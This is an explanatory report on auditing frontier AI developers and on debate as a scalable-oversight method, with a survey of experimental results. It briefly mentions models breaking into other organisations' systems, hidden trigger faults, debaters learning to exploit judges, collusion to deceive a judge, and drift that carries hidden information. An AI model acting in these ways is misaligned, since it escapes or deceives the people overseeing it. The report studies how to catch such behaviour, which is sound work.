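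The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December. It will have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date. Each company writes the standards its auditor is supposed to apply, and can hire the auditor a month before those standards are ready. An auditor hired on the last day would have at most a month to find anything before the committee's target date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

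The companies hire the auditors, so they presumably also pay them and can replace them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

An auditor's independence may depend heavily on who inside the company hires it. Since the reforms of 2002, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to let a committee of independent directors appoint the financial auditor and set its pay, so executives can't simply dismiss an auditor they dislike. The accord's board committee could do the same job. Mascellino describes the committee as receiving the auditor's reports but doesn't mention it choosing the auditor.

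Under the accord, a bad finding would go to the same committee, and the company would decide how to respond. The four layers do not require the company to publish the finding or delay a model. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, but that was OpenAI's own choice.

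It is also unclear what would happen to a company that broke its promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies that deceive consumers. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. The accord does leave room for later laws, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

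### Audit laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised lawmakers on the bill, which Governor Pritzker has signed. The act also has rules on access to the audit results, how long to keep them, and what to publish.

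The act places the duty on developers, which suggests that they will choose and pay their own auditors, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. But a bad report could matter more in Illinois, because the act requires developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and to follow it. An auditor who found a developer ignoring its framework would have evidence of a breach of the law, whereas New York's auditors can find a large gap between groups without finding any breach of the audit law. The state would still have to act on the evidence, and a developer could make itself hard to fault by writing a vague framework.

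California passed two laws about AI auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check whether a developer follows its safety rules and the law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. As the Transparency Coalition summarises them, neither law requires developers to be audited.

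The ban on unregistered auditors should help keep out incompetent ones. But if California counts the outside investigations that Deb Raji wants to protect as audits, journalists and academics might have to register before doing them. A definition that covered only paid audits of a client would avoid this.

For now, Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of verification organisations and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

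Illinois has ordered audits before California's working groups have set any standards and before Virginia has decided whether to license auditors. In the meantime, auditors can use an existing standard. The Transparency Coalition says the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the one that NIST, the federal standards institute, published in 2023 and is now revising. The framework is voluntary, and state lawmakers are using it as a baseline.

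### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

An auditor's access can range from the public chatbot to the company's private records. An auditor with more access can usually do everything that one with less can, but each kind of access lets auditors answer a different question.

| What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public model | How the model responds to the prompts tried | How it responds to others, and what it could do without its safeguards |
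| Queries to a version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to get past |
| The model's weights | Some of how the model works inside, and how it behaves after further training | How the company uses and supervises it |
| Internal records and interviews with staff | Whether the company follows its own rules and what has already gone wrong | Anything that nobody wrote down or will talk about |

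Queries are cheap and easy for another team to repeat, but they can miss a fault that only appears in unusual conditions. For example, a model might behave badly only when a prompt contains one particular eight-digit number. There are 100 million such numbers, so an auditor who tried a million of them would have a 1% chance of finding the right one. An auditor who queries the public chatbot also learns nothing about a model that the company only uses internally.

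Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. An auditor who has them can look for signs of the hidden fault inside the model, or train the model further to see whether bad behaviour comes out. Neither method is certain to work, because researchers still understand only part of what goes on inside large models. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, so a developer has good reason not to send them anywhere. It could let the auditor work with them on the company's computers, but the company could then see everything the auditor tried.

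An auditor cannot tell from querying a model or inspecting its weights whether the company acts on warnings. According to Duball, The New York Times reported in September, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and that the concerns were ignored. A team from the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research did get deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR's report in October 2026 described gaps that OpenAI then addressed.

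An auditor also needs a method for turning records and interviews into a finding. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers tools for this, including a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life and interview questions to find out whether those people did their jobs. The assessor then rates both the process and its results against a description of good practice. Rating the results should help the assessor catch a bad product even when the company's paperwork is excellent.

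The accord's auditors will need internal records because they are meant to assess internal controls, but none of the four layers specifies which records they may see. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from Britain's technology department (DSIT), lists access to information among the main problems of the audit market, along with quality and skills.

A company can also limit an audit by choosing what the auditor examines. Desai warns that customers may take a favourable report on a narrow question as an endorsement of the whole system. Suppose a developer manages ten kinds of risk and has serious problems with three. An auditor who picks four at random, and always finds the problems in them, has an 83% chance of reporting at least one. If the company knows where its problems are and picks four other risks, an equally skilled and honest auditor will report none.

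### Auditors chosen by the developer

Under the accord, developers will choose their own auditors, and there are some good reasons to let them. Developers know which specialists understand their models, they can start quickly, and they may share more with people they trust. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes several uses for outside assessors, such as testing whether a company's safety conclusions hold up under a different method, or adding expertise and staff when the company is short of them.

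The second use is closer to consulting than auditing. An assessor who helps a developer run its tests in March may be reluctant to report in June that the tests were poor. Desai makes the same point about firms that judge controls they helped design.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The risk is greater for frontier audits because so few companies need them. Gujarat's auditors had hundreds of plants to work for, so losing one client would not have ruined a firm. Only six companies signed the accord, so an auditor who upsets one may worry about losing work from the other five.

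Assessors may depend on a developer for access even if they take none of its money. A group whose research requires early access to new models can lose that access after a harsh report. Groups that depend less on developers can be more blunt. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" for the organisation.

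The Transparency Coalition has more faith in reputation. It compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the fraudulent accounts of the energy company Enron. Fear of the same fate should make other auditors careful. But Andersen also had a reputation to lose, and still approved the accounts. It was punished only because Enron's collapse exposed the fraud. An AI auditor would keep its reputation if it overlooked a danger that never materialised, or harm that nobody traced to the model.

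### Licences for auditors

A licensing body could require auditors to prove their skills and revoke the licences of those who do bad work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) finds that AI assurance (checking and vouching for AI systems) is fragmented and largely ad hoc, and considers the case for turning it into a profession.

Licensing auditors does little to change their incentives if the developer can still choose any licensed auditor. Auditors in Gujarat could lose their certificates for false reports, yet they still passed dirty plants. A licensing body would need to re-check some audits to know whose licence to take away.

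The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks outside assessment can help but is easy to get wrong. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it expects outsiders to have fewer conflicts of interest than a developer's own staff and to bring a wider range of expertise. But even licensed auditors would find it hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to know and to predict how people will use a model, and experts don't agree on which risks matter most.

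CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen, for example, if a law gave developers with a clean audit a defence against lawsuits. An injured person would then have to argue against the auditor's report as well as the company's lawyers, much as critics of Robodebt had to argue against the Ombudsman's report. Such a defence would encourage developers to have audits, but it would also give them another reason to pick an auditor likely to pass them.

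CDT cites New York City's hiring law as a warning because the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much. However, CDT (2025) observes that testing a system against a defined standard for a specific harm can be very persuasive and can lead to a concrete result, such as keeping a product off the market. A broad review may find problems that nobody had thought to define, but a developer can more easily dispute what those findings mean.

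### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that AI developers no longer choose their own auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh, who wrote it, argue that nobody relies on a carmaker's own word about crash safety or lets a drug company certify its own medicine, yet people still depend on AI tests run by the developer or by a vendor it selected. They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee auditors, assign them to developers, and pay them with fees collected from the industry.

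This is close to the Gujarat reforms, except that the federation's four main recommendations don't include re-checking the auditors' work. A clearinghouse that oversees auditors could easily add that.

A bigger difference is that the industry's fees would be voluntary. Gujarat's plants could not leave the scheme if they disliked their auditor. If six developers paid equal fees, each one that left would take a sixth of the money with it, so the clearinghouse might hesitate to send anyone a strict auditor. A state could reduce this risk by accepting only the clearinghouse's audits under a law like Illinois's. A developer that left would then have to break the law or stop doing business in that state.

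The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors to a federal inspectorate partly because it expects two Supreme Court rulings to make agencies less expert and more partisan. *Loper Bright* ended the practice of courts deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But a federal clearinghouse that assigns auditors might have the same weakness. If the president can dismiss the people who run it, they may be careful about which auditor they send to a company the president likes. Private auditors would still write the reports, which gives some protection because the clearinghouse would have to replace several firms to suppress an unwelcome view.

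A think tank called interface has a similar proposal for Europe. It wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators, public grants to help build the market for them, and developers to feel confident about sharing sensitive information with them. That last aim is sensible up to a point, but developers may feel most confident with evaluators who rarely find problems.

CDT mentions another design, in which outside assessors work inside the developer. They would see far more than an annual visitor and could notice problems early. But they would also get to know the people they were assessing, so the cultural capture that Kwak describes would be a particular risk. Rotating assessors between companies might help, though each new assessor would have to learn the company's systems.

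### Testing by the government

The government can also test the models itself. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The agreements build on earlier ones from the Biden administration.

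Government testers don't depend on developers for their pay, and they know things that private auditors can't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the government's classified intelligence, secure computers, and expertise in nuclear, biological and chemical defence. An auditor may need all of these to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI would probably also find one federal process easier to deal with than a different law in each state, but its point about expertise is still good.

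The public may learn very little from these tests. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models and would share it only with a select group of companies. In September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked Trump to release it (ARI, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer could train its model to pass a published test, and some questions about weapons are themselves dangerous. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which risks it tests for, what counts as a failure, and what happens after one. Outsiders need that information to understand what it means for a model to pass.

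The government also has its own interests. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to stifle the growth of AI, which he described as a race with China. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation changed any decision about testing, so it doesn't show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. But an auditor's client would want to know about such a tie, and because the process is voluntary and unpublished, outsiders can't check whether the donation affected it.

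Government testing and private audits can complement each other. CAISI could test what a model can do with dangerous knowledge, while an auditor checks whether staff followed the company's rules. A developer might still present a pass from one as if it covered both.

### Audit firms' interest in audits

Several of the people calling for more audits would profit from them. Desai, for example, runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, clear methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of auditors' work. Most of this is good advice, but it would also make it harder for new firms to compete with already accredited ones like Schellman.

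She argues that an assessor must be free to report bad news without pressure to soften it, but her list does not include having someone other than the developer choose the auditor. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that who chooses the auditor matters a great deal, but under such a change an established firm would lose the benefit of its client relationships. A disclosure rule helps readers discount a friendly report, but it doesn't stop the developer from hiring a friendlier firm the next year.

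According to an estimate cited by interface, AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030. Such forecasts are often too high, but even a small part of it would give audit firms a strong reason to lobby for compulsory audits and to favour the kinds they already sell. Accountants are also entering the market. Desai describes a new product that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent testing suits products that change often, and it also gives assessors a steady income.

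Firms that sell audits have practical knowledge that legislators lack, such as how clients try to narrow an audit's scope. Desai also warns that audits could become too expensive for small developers, which we would not expect from someone interested only in fees. Legislators should probably listen to audit firms about how to do the work, but rely on others to decide who chooses the auditors.

### What the audits do for ordinary users

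The accord's controls mainly cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Illinois requires a framework for catastrophic risks. A developer could do well on all of these while its chatbot gave thousands of tenants bad legal advice, and its auditor would have no reason to notice.

There is a good case for starting with catastrophic risks, because a court can't undo an epidemic the way it can order a refund for a billing error. The public is also worried about large-scale harm. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to stop AI from seriously harming society. Audits of these risks could also protect people who have no other intermediary. For example, the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered without permission could hardly have inspected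 the models beforehand. If an audit led a developer to fix its controls, even people who had never used AI would benefit.

But an audit of this kind gives no remedy to someone already harmed, who can't ask the auditor to look at her case. At best, a published report might help her lawyer show that the company knew about a problem. That possibility gives developers a reason to keep reports short and private, as it did for employers in New York. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm to Americans. Audits and liability may work better together than he suggests, because a court needs evidence and an auditor with access to internal records could supply it.

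CDT warns that outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. Auditors could cover at least some of these without much difficulty. For example, a panel of housing lawyers could check 1,000 of a chatbot's answers to real tenants' questions. If they found 100 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 8% and 12%. Another panel could repeat the check, and the auditor could publish separate figures for areas such as housing, benefits and employment. Lawyers would disagree about some of the answers, and the figures would need updating whenever the model changed.

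The tenant at the start of this report had no way to know how often her chatbot was wrong. She could use a published error rate to decide whether to wait for an appointment at a law clinic, but she still would not know which of her nine claims to drop.

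## AI systems arguing before a judge who knows less than they do

A second AI system might help the tenant choose which claims to drop. It would attack each claim while the first system defended it, and the tenant or someone acting for her would judge the argument. Researchers call this method debate and study it as a form of scalable oversight.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a simple game. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one system gains what the other loses. Training repeats the game many times and adjusts each system to win more often.

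Having AI systems argue against each other before a judge may make them honest, because lying may be harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent with the facts, but an opponent can refute it by finding one inconsistency. If lying is harder, a system that has learned to win these arguments will tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

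"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska wasn't the best choice.

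The judge doesn't have to compare every possible answer, only to follow one line of argument in which each side picks its strongest reply, and this can save a great deal of work. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test, and doubling the range would add only one more round.

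Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to quick calculations can, by hearing two debaters argue, settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that identified a handwritten digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Neither could lie about a pixel, so the judge always had some solid evidence.

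### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

Economists have a separate argument for setting advocates against each other. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered a decision-maker who can't see how hard an investigator works and can base pay only on the final decision.

For example, suppose a manager will raise a department's budget if there is good reason only to raise it, cut it if there is good reason only to cut it, and otherwise leave it alone. If she pays a neutral investigator when the budget stays the same, he can earn the money by doing nothing. If she pays him when the budget changes, he should stop as soon as he finds one good reason, because a reason on the other side would cancel it and cost him his fee. So it is hard to pay him in a way that makes him investigate both sides properly. She could instead hire two people and pay one if the budget goes up and the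 other if it goes down, which gives each an incentive to keep looking.

*Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts in which the manager pays for evidence, and finds that partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents.

Arguing against each other doesn't make either advocate candid. Someone paid to argue for a higher budget will hide a reason to cut it, and the manager has to rely on the other advocate to find that reason. If only one side has an advocate, as in most American eviction cases, the decision-maker may never hear it. AI debate uses similar rewards, since each debater is rewarded only for winning the verdict. But an AI system may already know the facts that count against its answer, so the problem is more often getting someone to reveal them than getting someone to look for them.

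### Consultancy, or one expert with an unknown motive

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, a method that researchers can compare with debate to find out what a second debater adds. A single expert argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. The expert has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

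A person who relies on one lawyer, doctor or chatbot is in much the same position, because she can question the expert but has nobody to contradict the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this comparison to a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer.

Consultancy tests how well people catch a bad expert, but real experts are usually right more than half the time, so its accuracy figures don't tell us how often chatbot users go wrong. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of all consultancies, which implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time. A user who simply believed it would also be right 90% of the time, but one who questioned it with the same success as these judges would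 be right about 85% of the time, because she would reject some good answers. She would presumably be less suspicious if she knew the chatbot's record.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

The first experiments to favour debate used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

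The most common cause of judges' errors in consultancies, accounting for 52% of them, was failing to get the key passage from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote it. Judges of debates made other mistakes, such as stopping after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers and quoted little useful evidence.

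Better AI debaters changed that in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which had language models argue about the same kind of story. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. This raised the accuracy of AI judges in debates but lowered it in consultancies. Training a chatbot to please users may therefore make it a worse adviser for anyone who hears only its side.

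A judge who can't see the text under debate gains just from hearing quotations, which a judge who can see everything may not need. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and it made little or no difference on the other tasks. Kenton and colleagues accept that consultancy is probably a weak method to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

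They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a real chatbot does. The judge found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In debates, the judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice but slightly worse at accepting a right one.

In the tenant's dispute, a debater could quote the statute on deposits to her, much as the debaters in the experiments quoted the stories. But judging whether a court would accept that the noise was bad enough to win a claim takes legal skill, and the experiments give less reason to expect debate to help with that.

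### Judges who start with an opinion

People reading about an invented spaceship have no stake in the answer. Irving and colleagues had worried that judges might side with whichever debater told them what they already believed. Two newer experiments examined this possibility.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. People with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

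The consultancies also show that a lone adviser can talk a judge out of the right answer. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended up wrong about half the time.

A larger experiment had weaker results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Each person judged one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultancy.

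The rise is statistically significant, but it probably overstates how much debate helped. The question had two possible answers, so a group that began with 41% right would move towards 50% just by guessing again. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, who could quite easily get 57.6% right by guessing at random. The 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be chance. These debaters had no hidden text to quote, which may be why judges gained less than in the story experiments.

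| Experiment | Judge's accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50%, by guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 51% before consultancy, 41% before debate | 49% | 58% |

Several judges may do better than one. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's verdicts into panels and gave confident members more weight, the panels were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the case afterwards added nothing. Individual judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A service that used human judges could therefore act on confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

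### AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI systems to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is almost certainly not due to chance.

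Adding more AI judges didn't help when they were all copies of one model. Outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one. Copies of one model probably share too many mistakes to correct each other. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of these mixed results. The study used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. Neither had to argue against its own assessment of the answer. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the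 other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two cases where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so one good critique may provide most of the benefit with fewer resources.

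Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They estimated that debate would let a weaker system oversee one 400 points stronger 51.7% of the time, compared with 9% to 14% for their three other methods. These estimates allow for a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. The chain fails if any link fails, so a chain of three links that each succeed 80% of the time would succeed only 51% of the time. The success rate falls further as the top system gets stronger.

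The original idea was to train models to win debates, but most of these experiments only asked existing models to debate. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that did train them. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical answers, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A follow-up by Kenton's group found that models trained through debate were less prone to cheat to get rewards than models given ordinary training from AI feedback. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the term "debate hacking" for models learning to persuade at the expense of truth. It proposes a process closer to mediation, in which the systems try to resolve their disagreement.

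### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can rely on a lie that would not survive inspection, as long as nobody can find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics problems and found that the dishonest side could often build an argument with many plausible steps, at least one of them false. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say where the mistake was.

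Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that mathematicians know is the product of smaller numbers, though nobody has found them. The liar claims that it has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false, but to say which, she would have to make progress on finding the factors, which is far harder than proving that they exist. The method that worked for counting primes fails here because Bob can't tell which half contains the lie.

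A judge who checks a few random steps of a long argument will probably miss a single false one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge also can't reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need them. But if each of 1,000 steps is 99.9% likely to be right, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. An honest debater might then have to admit that her own argument could contain a mistake, which is also what a liar's opponent would say about the liar's argument.

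Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against a much more powerful dishonest one. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge, which takes much of the effort that debate was attractive for saving.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two sides different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. If Alice thinks one of his estimates is wrong, she must say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If she can't find a bad estimate, Bob wins.

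Bob no longer has to find the hidden mistake when Alice's argument is too tangled for either of them to check. He can instead give low probabilities to many of its steps, and Alice can't show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable. For example, a programmer who submits code that nobody can follow would have to provide enough tests to make it believable. The proof shows that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has.

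An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps all being true. The conclusion is about 90% likely if each step is 99.9% likely, but only 37% likely if each step is 99% likely. Nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to rely on such an argument, so the rules reject it even when it is correct, and Alice loses if she can't find a stable argument for a true claim.

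The theorem also assumes that the problem can be split into parts that humans eventually judge correctly, and that training finds the strategies it describes. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The proof is about an idealised game, and experiments still have to test whether real models and judges behave like Alice and Bob.

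### What a human intermediary could do in a debate

Judging debates on users' behalf is the most obvious job for a human intermediary and the one with the most evidence. Practised judges may do better than ordinary users. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of human debates, though some of them may have been lucky. But the sessions run by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes each, so someone judging at that speed for seven hours a day would get through about 38 questions, far fewer than a popular chatbot answers.

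The original proposal avoids this limit by using judges only in training. The trained system answers users directly, without a debate, so a few hundred judges could improve the answers everyone receives. The tenant would benefit, but no judge would look at her case. The company would probably choose and pay the judges, as it does its auditors.

An intermediary could also instruct a debater to argue for the user, as a lawyer does for a client. None of the experiments tested this. They gave each debater an answer to defend or let it choose one, without telling it what a particular person wanted. The finding that a single critique provides most of the benefit is encouraging, since a law clinic could afford to run one on each of the tenant's claims. But the critics that Elasky and colleagues tested were as capable as the models they criticised, and a clinic with a cheaper model might not get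 the same benefit. Irving and colleagues also warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the weaker one can't refute.

Michael and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the courts, where prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence than the defence. Using the same model for both sides would make the debaters equally skilled, but a company would still hold records that the user's debater couldn't see. Winning the argument may not be enough, since lawyers in eviction cases achieved little when no remedy was available. A warden, an AI model that advises the user privately, would not need a judge.

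Choosing the question may matter more than either of these jobs. Nearly all the experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed to know when the judge was right. But users often have to decide between things they value. A debate about whether the Memphis tenant who used a wheelchair could win in court might have reached the correct answer without helping him, whereas someone who had talked to him would have asked how to delay the move.

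Michael and colleagues point out that debaters answering real users would have to learn about the users' situations and goals, and could persuade them to accept a version of the question that leads to an answer against their interests. Irving and colleagues thought it reasonable to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, even if it worked for identifying pictures of cats and dogs. There is little evidence that a debate on one question helps people answer the next. Carro and colleagues asked some participants about a different point on the same subject after the debate, and 58.4% were right. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

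Even a debate that reaches the right answer can mislead. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that debaters can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and may choose the set that serves another purpose. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can push every report slightly in one direction without losing, and over many rounds this can convey a lot of information unrelated to the question. Similarly, a chatbot company's debaters might argue accurately about the tenant's deposit but leave her with the impression that suing is always a mistake. Holland and colleagues suggest that the opposing debater look for persistent drift across rounds as well as single errors. That works for numbers, but checking for slanted prose would probably require a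 person who reads many debates and knows what they tend to leave out.

That reader would be doing part of an auditor's job. The rest is easier to specify, because Elasky and colleagues propose that, before a system goes into use, someone check whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge tests what the critic says. An auditor could do both with a few hundred questions whose answers are known, such as old legal disputes that a panel of lawyers has reviewed. The results would apply only to similar questions, and the auditor would have to repeat the test when the company changed either model.

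An auditor would also have to check whether the debaters really oppose each other. In most of the experiments, both were copies of one model, and in practice both may come from the company whose product is in question. Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters argue in earnest, and warn that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, since neither debater gains by helping the other. But only someone with access to the training records can confirm that the company used it.

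Two debaters can fail a user without colluding. If both are copies of a model that a company has trained not to discuss its own legal liability, neither will raise the subject, even when doing so would help it win. The auditor could bring in a debater from another developer, which wouldn't have that restriction and might not have the same blind spots. But Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. A company could allow this between two copies of its own model, but would have good reason not to let a competitor's model read its model's internal activity.

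## An AI adviser that watches another AI on the user's behalf

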